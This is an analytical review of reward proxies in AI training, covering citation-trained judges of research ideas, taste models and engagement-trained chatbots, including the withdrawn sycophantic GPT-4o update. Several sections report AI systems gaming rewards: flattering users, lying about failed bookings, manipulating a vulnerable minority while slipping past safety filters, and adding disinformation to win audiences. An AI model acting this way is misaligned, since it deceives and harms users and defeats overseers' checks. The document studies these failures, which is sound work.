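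Citations also account for less of the improvement than the headline figure suggests. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had scored 77.3 per cent on the citation test rewarded the generator during training. When the researchers instead used the same model without citation training, which had scored only 58.1 per cent, the generator still beat its untrained version 73.0 per cent of the time. Training the judge on citations raised that win rate by 8.5 percentage points. Much of what the generator learned may therefore be what language models generally favour in a research proposal.

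A generator could also win by improving how it describes an idea instead of the idea itself. The judge sees only the title and abstract that the generator writes. Because nobody has done the study, the generator can promise any result in the abstract, unlike researchers reporting what they found.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations reflect the average interests of a whole field, but a scientist choosing a project may want ideas that suit their own interests. Two papers from late 2026 describe systems trained on individual preferences.

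Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, start from the observation that two researchers can agree about a proposal's qualities and still disagree about whether to pursue it. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and predicts a researcher's choice from the differences between two proposals' scores. Leaving aside some adjustments for special cases, the formula is

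U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where each x is the first proposal's lead on one criterion and each w is the weight that the researcher gives to that criterion. If U is positive, the system predicts that the researcher will choose the first proposal. Suppose a proposal leads by 2 points on novelty and trails by 1 on generality. A researcher who weights the two equally would choose it, since 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who gives generality three times the weight would reject it, since 2 − 3 = −1.

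The system first learns general weights from how earlier research turned out and how other scientists received it, then adjusts them using only 15 comparisons from each researcher. In a study with seven specialists in quantum algorithms, it captured opposite preferences about the same pairs of proposals. Fan and colleagues also report that personalised rankings brought up more proposals that users went on to inspect, refine or pursue. Pursuing a proposal is a serious commitment, but users may inspect one only because its title is intriguing.

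*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a generator on individual taste. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the team fitted a separate reward model to each rater. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model correctly predicted which idea a PhD researcher had rated higher. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

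| Ratings used to train the reward model | Predicting PhD researcher 1 | Predicting PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra's | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash's | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's ratings predicted the other's better than any language model's scores did. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because the people gave one overall rating while the language models scored qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and their reward models also saw a literature review. Individual taste made little difference for the first researcher, in line with Gangloff's finding about mathematicians, and somewhat more for the second. Fan and colleagues found sharper disagreements, but nine people across the two studies are too few to say how much scientists'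 tastes usually differ.

Gu and colleagues tried to stop the generator from scoring well through presentation alone. Before the reward model scores an idea, another language model rewrites it in neutral language, removing promotional wording and unjustified certainty. A separate quality judge then deducts up to one point for each of five faults: misrepresenting evidence, repeating earlier work, being impractical, being unimportant, and having a plan that does not fit the question. The generator also loses points for excessive length or the wrong format.

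The researchers trained a generator to satisfy a model of Terra's preferences, without the five quality deductions. Terra preferred the full system's idea to this generator's in 69 of 76 comparisons. This looks like over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy score so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse. The experiment did not compare this generator with an untrained one, so it is unclear whether training made its ideas worse or just improved them less. Removing the neutral rewriting had a smaller effect, with Terra favouring the full system by 45 to 31, a margin that could be due to chance.

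The results from human judges are weaker than those from the language models. Two PhD researchers compared ideas from Gu and colleagues' TIGER generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model. One chose TIGER's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give a combined total at least this high about 8 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues did not carry out any of the ideas either.

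### Citations and replication

Researchers in psychology and economics have repeated enough published experiments to test whether findings that replicate are cited more. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. Three large projects had between them repeated an experiment from each paper, and a finding counted as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original.

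By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* (2021) reported this difference as a ratio, saying that other papers cited the failures "over 150 times more often". If the replicated papers had 200 citations each, 153 more would give the failures 353, whereas 150 times as many would give them 30,000. The true gap of about 16 citations a year is still large, since papers in the two leading economics journals typically received between 6 and 10 a year.

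Before the repeat experiments, experts bet on the results, and their bets predicted fairly well which findings would replicate. The papers they doubted had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accepted these papers because reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting, but they acknowledge that their data cannot test this explanation.

If they are right, selection alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a journal accepts papers that are sound or striking and rejects the rest. Every unsound paper it publishes must be striking, so soundness and interest will be negatively correlated among its published papers even if they are unrelated among the submissions. Tong and colleagues' judge learned from preprints, which do not have to pass journal review, so the pattern may be weaker or absent in its training data. But a reward can recreate the trade-off.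 TIGER's reward subtracts quality deductions from the taste score, so an idea that loses a point for being completely impractical can make it up by appealing more strongly to the researcher.

Other studies have found a weaker link between citations and failure to replicate. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* analysed 190 studies from eight replication projects and found that citations did not predict which results would replicate. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also treats citations as a good measure of scientific interest that does not predict replicability. On this evidence, choosing ideas by their expected citations would neither favour false results nor screen them out.

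Researchers also disagree about how much a paper's citations fall after a failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap after the failed replications were published, and only 12 per cent of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers and estimated that a published failure lowered a paper's citations by an average of 14 per cent over 14 years. Even after a decline of that size, a refuted paper would keep most of its citations, and a judge trained on citation counts would learn to favour papers like it.

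All of this evidence comes from psychology and other experimental fields that study people. Tong and colleagues trained their judge mostly on computer science, mathematics and physics, where errors may be discovered in different ways and at different speeds.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts' excitement about a proposal is another possible source of reward. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how much of that excitement remains once somebody does the research. They had previously asked experts to rate research ideas about language models, some written by people and others by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the experts had scored the system's ideas higher.

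For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea from that collection. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the model. Each researcher chose a broad topic and received an idea at random, without knowing its source. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the ideas' sources, scored the finished projects.

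The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | Model ideas, before and after | Extra fall for model ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, then 4.90 | 5.78, then 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40, then 4.48 | 5.65, then 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, then 4.78 | 6.00, then 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60, then 3.97 | 5.38, then 3.41 | 1.35 |

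Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas started significantly ahead and finished behind, but the final differences were not significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. When they treated all 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. Counting each idea once is safer because reviews of the same project have a lot in common. The study therefore shows that the model's initial lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

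Much of the early enthusiasm had rested on assumptions. One reviewer had written that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that the method might not work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the methods had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned.

Reviewers had also given some proposals credit for work that was unlikely to happen. One of the model's ideas called for native speakers of several languages to assess the results, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The participant replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the project for having no human evaluation. In total, participants replaced human evaluations in six of the model's ideas and in none of the human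 ideas. Excluding those six did not change the study's conclusions, so they explain only a small part of the drop.

A reward for expert excitement would encourage a generator to make more promises of this kind. The results may not apply to other kinds of research, though, because all the ideas were about prompting language models. Models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, may also be better at proposing studies that people can carry out.

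### The case for citations

The experts in this study could not reliably pick good ideas in advance, which makes citations look less bad by comparison. Their scores for the proposals hardly predicted the scores for the finished projects. For the human ideas, the correlation between the two was 0.16 for overall quality and 0.21 for excitement. For the model's ideas it was −0.09 and −0.32, so the proposals that excited reviewers most tended, if anything, to become less exciting papers. With only 24 ideas, a correlation as strong as −0.32 would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. Each finished project also had only four or five reviewers, and noise in their scores would hide part of any real relationship.

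These experts judged plans, whereas the specialists who bet on replications judged completed experiments and were asked directly whether the findings would hold up. The specialists' success suggests that people can judge reliability fairly well when they have results to look at and a specific question to answer. Citation counts and excitement scores are collected without asking anyone whether the findings will hold up.

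Citations have the advantage of coming after the work, over several years, from people who have been able to read its results and try its methods. But those people may not have checked it. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly for their rhetorical value, to persuade readers that their own work is sound. It adds that Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, thought citations reflected a source's usefulness rather than its quality. A widely used dataset and a convenient but false claim can both be useful to an author who cites them.

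A score based on citations is therefore more defensible for deciding which ideas to test than for deciding which to believe. The simulations in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* use citations this way, treating only the most cited findings as worth replicating. An interesting but wrong idea then wastes one test. Tong and colleagues' generator has no such test, because its reward depends entirely on the judge's prediction. Basing the reward on the results of carrying out the ideas would add one, but at much greater cost.

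### Famous problems as a proxy for understanding

Testing can show that a result is correct, but a correct result may still lack what made people want it. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) write in *After Math* that it intensified comparisons with the defeat of human champions at chess and Go. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

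Tao and colleagues call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that mathematicians made certain problems famous partly because nobody could solve them without new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that such ideas existed. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies produce solutions quickly and announce them before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work, the number of solved problems can rise without a matching rise in understanding. Tao and colleagues fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could even make it harder for new ideas to develop.

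This differs from the trouble with citations because the proofs can be entirely correct. Solving a problem becomes a weaker proxy for understanding it because the connection between the two depended on how people used to solve problems. Cohn (2026) adds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, since people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If so, a field that collected answers without understanding them would also get worse at choosing its next questions.

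The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not every mathematician agreed with it. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and a classification of the finite simple groups that, at thousands of pages, no single person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. Tao and colleagues also think mathematicians must develop AI's ideas and connect them to the rest of the subject, but warn that this work takes time and depends on people willing to do it.

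## Training chatbots and writers on engagement

A company that runs a chatbot gets reactions from users within minutes, whereas citations take years to build up. It can record whether users reply, press a heart or come back the next day, and train on this data. Several companies have published tests of such training on real customers, but these mostly measure engagement and provide little evidence of how the extra use affected people. Academic researchers have looked harder for harm, usually using language models to simulate users.

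### From chat log to reward

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how they made a chatbot on the app more engaging without paying anyone to rate its responses. They consider engagement the critical property of a social chatbot, so they treat longer conversations and return visits almost as goals in themselves. Their method has four steps:

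1. The app logs each conversation, including whether the user replied, asked for a different response or gave a star rating.
2. A program labels each response as engaging or not, according to what the user did next.
3. A small reward model learns to predict these labels from the conversation so far and the response.
4. When a user writes something, the chatbot drafts four responses, and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest.

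The reward model only picks among the chatbot's drafts and does not change the chatbot itself. This limits how much selecting for a high score can shift the chatbot's behaviour, since the reward model cannot select a trick that appears in none of the drafts.

The label for continued conversation depends on how many more messages the user sends after a response. If the threshold is two, the first four responses in a six-response conversation are labelled engaging and the last two are not, even if the user stopped because dinner was ready. Accidental endings like that should average out over millions of conversations. But if a certain kind of response tends to leave people satisfied and content to stop, that effect won't average out, and the reward model will learn to score such responses lower.

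Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests, which randomly assign real users to different versions of a product. One test followed new users for 30 days and compared a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
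| The user does not ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. For example, if 10 per cent of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised the figure to about 13 per cent. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether users came back. A user who asks for a different response is rejecting the one they got, so a reward model that favours responses less likely to prompt such requests may simply make the chatbot better. On this evidence, return visits are a more reassuring measure than conversation length. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the conversations benefited users, and someone can return every day out of a habit they would like to break.

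Star ratings were much less useful than large amounts of behavioural data. Users gave the maximum four stars in 84 per cent of their ratings, and a reward model that predicted four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. For reward models trained on behavioural data, each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in model size added about 5. A company with many users therefore has an advantage in making its chatbot engaging, even without a better language model.

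### Hearts and farewells

Meta went further and trained the chatbot itself on live reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's responses. Only about one response in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. New users whose share of responses with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

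They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, which gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28 per cent more. If the starting rate was one heart per 1,000 responses, the larger increase amounts to about three extra hearts per 10,000 responses.

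Both versions trained on hearts scored lower for helpfulness and safety, and the one that weighted hearts more heavily lost more helpfulness. The paper's introduction describes gains of up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but this fits the middle version better than the one that achieved 28 per cent. The reward model for hearts also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset the lower scores.

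When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began ending its responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a farewell is an easy way to attract one. Chai's label for continued conversation would instead have pushed a chatbot away from farewells. Neither reward depends on whether the person had finished what they came to do.

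Han and colleagues nevertheless found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. Their reward model's average score also predicted the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts. The researchers suggest using the model to decide whether to release a new version, alongside checks on accuracy and safety, because relying on it alone would mostly favour a positive tone.

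### The case for engagement

People may well use a chatbot more because it has improved. Meta's work on social chatbots offers some of the best evidence for this. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and states that the goal is to increase engagement. Meta released eight versions to the public from July 2024 onwards and tested each on real users for seven days. Seven of the eight increased both of Meta's summary measures of use, breadth of engagement by up to 8.8 per cent and depth by up to 19.4 per cent.

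The model also got better at staying in character. Its rate of following instructions rose from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent, and its rate of violating them fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent. A person who creates a gruff pirate presumably wants it to stay gruff, so the model improved by a standard other than engagement.

However, the model probably followed instructions better because Meta trained it to, not because of the engagement training. In a separate group of tasks, trained annotators challenged the characters, tagged responses that broke the instructions and rewrote them when every available response failed. The project therefore shows that a developer can raise engagement and improve something else at the same time, but not that engagement leads to improvement.

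Live reactions also played a smaller part than the project's aim suggests. Nie and colleagues found them noisy even after heavy filtering, and based their main reward on annotators' comparisons of how engaging responses were. They tried several predictions of user behaviour but used only two to select training examples: whether the user would continue within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs up. They also removed many comparisons in which one response was much longer or had many more emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to favour length or emojis for their own sake. A developer who trained directly on raw reactions would lack these protections.

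Seven days is also a short time to judge a social chatbot. A user could enjoy a week of livelier conversation but, after six months, regret the time they spent chatting. The published tests would measure only the enjoyment.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in this kind of test, but it made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

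OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users' feedback can also favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Meta had faced a similar trade-off when it gave hearts more weight.

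The company had several chances to notice the problem:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.
- In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI had to choose between the figures and the testers' impressions, and went with the figures. It later called this the wrong decision.

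Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and one, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI soon had to withdraw the model, although it had done well on return visits, the same measure that looked reassuring in Chai's data.

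Users in the test had liked HH, but many users complained as soon as it became the default, possibly because people enjoy a single compliment and notice constant flattery only after many conversations or when they compare experiences online. A thumbs-up rates one response at a time, so it would miss a pattern like this. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily.

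It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, may have combined to cause it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither explanation is based on a published comparison of models trained with and without the new reward.

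OpenAI also trained on users' preferences beyond this one update. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. The Journal reported that early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning, so users evidently preferred them for other reasons.

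This may explain why withdrawing HH did not end the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases show serious harm among real users, but they can't show how much of it came from training on feedback, because some of these people might have had a crisis anyway and a chatbot can give dangerous responses for other reasons.

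After releasing the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate also lacks a comparison with similar people who do not use ChatGPT, so it indicates how many users may be vulnerable but not how many the chatbot harmed.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers can separate the effect of feedback from other causes by controlling the feedback, which is easier and more ethical with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's responses. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially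 good or bad ratings.

The researchers built four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. In each one, the simulated users gave better ratings to some kinds of bad response. For example, when the booking system failed without the user seeing the error, users gave poor ratings if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the other settings, it learned to encourage or agree with harmful ideas, usually within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

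Assuming that everybody rewards bad advice would be unrealistic, so in a further experiment on the therapy-like setting, only 2 per cent of the simulated users did so. Their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to respond harmfully to these users while treating the other 98 per cent appropriately. A different cue that distinguished the two groups was enough to produce the same result.

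The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently because this earned more reward than treating them alike, much as ordinary personalisation does. The training included no instruction to look for vulnerable people. A developer who checked a random sample of 100 conversations would find, on average, only two with susceptible users, and might attribute those to chance.

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent this by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. The model's scores on safety tests improved, but the harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy-like setting even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. A developer relying on those scores could have concluded that the problem was under control.

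They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried was reliably best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for the filter to detect as harmful, and would have been for a user too.

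Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the trained models from the original. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the differences in score disappeared. OpenAI had a similar experience with HH, but it had no required test for sycophancy, whereas Williams and colleagues ran tests that missed the problem.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided what their simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that the risky-choices setting is unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The study shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. The GPT-4o update suggests that real users reward agreement to some extent, but it does not show that ChatGPT learned to identify susceptible users.

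The experiments also suggest a reason to prefer paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection is weaker when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as some of Meta's did, because what they type can reveal something about them.

### Writing to win over an audience

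A model can also train on the reactions of a whole audience at once. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each text had to be based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each read two versions and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the models on the winning texts. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the models to predict what the audience members thought of each version.

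The table gives the results for text feedback. The first column of figures is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The other columns give the share of texts in which GPT-4o found misrepresentation of a product in one task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | False or misleading texts before | False or misleading texts after |
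|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of election statements with inflammatory populist rhetoric, such as attacks on the "radical progressive left", also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common. Throughout, the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

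El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look larger and more consistent than the results do. It reports "188.6% more disinformation" on social media, but this figure is for Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's disinformation fell by 29 per cent in the same task, although its posts also became more popular. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

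Harm still increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Some of the increase may have little to do with winning, however, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though training barely made them more popular. Training a model on its own output may make its writing less careful, and a comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how large this effect is.

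The count of false texts also mixes serious errors with small ones. In one of El and Zou's examples, a news article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people. The trained model wrote that the bombing had killed 80, which counts as disinformation.

In one check on the results, real people compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). This is close to its success rate with the simulated customers, so the simulation predicted real preferences fairly well for that model and task. The check did not cover election statements or social media posts, and it measured which product people would rather buy, not whether the pitch had misled them.

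### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies have selected posts for engagement for much longer than chatbot developers have trained on it, and researchers have compared those selections with what real users want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023, when Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or spending at least two minutes on it.

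With each participant's agreement, a browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order without being told which list each came from. Because most people choose whom to follow, comparing the two lists helps to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of those choices.

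The engagement ranking showed people more partisan posts and more hostility towards the political side they opposed, both by 0.24 standard deviations (the typical spread of scores in the chronological list). Its posts also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted before the study that the ranking would reduce the unpleasant feelings, because they assumed a platform needs to keep people in a good mood to bring them back.

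Participants also said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it. They rated the engagement ranking's posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement tracked their wishes a little. For political posts, however, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Someone judging by time spent would therefore have concluded that the ranking suited people much better than their answers showed.

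Ranking posts by what people say they want can show them less from the other political side. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers picked the ten posts each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that the person had rated. These lists were less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But they were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer posts from the other side, and they were about as hostile towards that side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced this hostility without making the lists more one-sided. Nobody used either kind of list on Twitter, so the study can't show how the lists would have affected people's behaviour.

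Twitter's algorithm chose among posts that people had already written, whereas a chatbot writes its responses for the person reading them. The comparison also covers a single moment, and users' tastes may change over months of use. Still, the comparison is direct evidence that what people engage with can differ from what they say they prefer, even when the same people are looking at the same material.

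### What developers say they optimise for

Researchers at Chai and Meta say they want social chatbots to be engaging. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) describes a different aim. The company says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to something useful.

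That reasoning is plausible for many uses, since someone who gets good help with a spreadsheet has a reason to return. It is less convincing as a safeguard, because HH had also brought people back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A target like this can influence which version a company releases even if training does not reward engagement.

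Commercial results have given OpenAI further reason to care about tone. The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the release of GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had recovered in 2026 thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at workplace tasks. Since tone and workplace performance changed together, their account does not show which one restored growth.

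TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI was also reducing GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4's use of "teaser-style phrasing", a habit that might increase engagement. Developers can test for such habits. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a language-model judge to look for tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for, such as cliffhangers, unfinished topics and remarks meant to make the user feel guilty for being away. Because the judge examines the chatbot's behaviour rather than users' responses, a chatbot cannot pass just by being popular. A judge could still miss subtler tactics, as the filter did in the booking experiment.

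*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may both talk for longer and bring up romance. But a reward model like Chai's learns from correlations, so it could give higher scores to such messages even if they didn't prolong conversations.

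Heavy use is also hard to interpret. Joint research by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse wellbeing, but it did not establish that one caused the other. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, for example. Either way, a company that treats every extra hour of use as a success would count some of its worst-off users among its biggest successes.

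People's attachment to GPT-4o raises the same difficulty. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, some users protested that its replacement was not on the same wavelength. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, which it estimates at about 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. Some of them may have lost something that helped them, but their loyalty alone does not show that it did, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked.

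## When an interest score turns into an engagement score

Chai and Meta set out to make their chatbots engaging. A developer who rewards a system for being interesting may not be aiming for engagement, but the system could still learn to exploit attention. Its outputs could seem more interesting without improving, or they could change what the audience finds interesting.

### Worth and appeal

Suppose every output has a worth, w, and a surface appeal, a, which covers anything else that makes it look interesting, such as a dramatic title. The interest score cannot separate the two and measures only their total:

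score = w + a

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the sum of its worth and its appeal. If worth and appeal are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chosen output scores about 4.6 on average. Half of that comes from appeal, so its average worth is about 2.3. Choosing by worth alone would have given an average worth of about 3.2.

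Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell curves, which here comes to

expected worth = score × variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of appeal)

If appeal varied twice as widely as worth, the winning score would rise to about 7.2 and the winner's worth would fall to about 1.4. Higher-scoring outputs would still have more worth on average, so stricter selection would never make the outputs worse.

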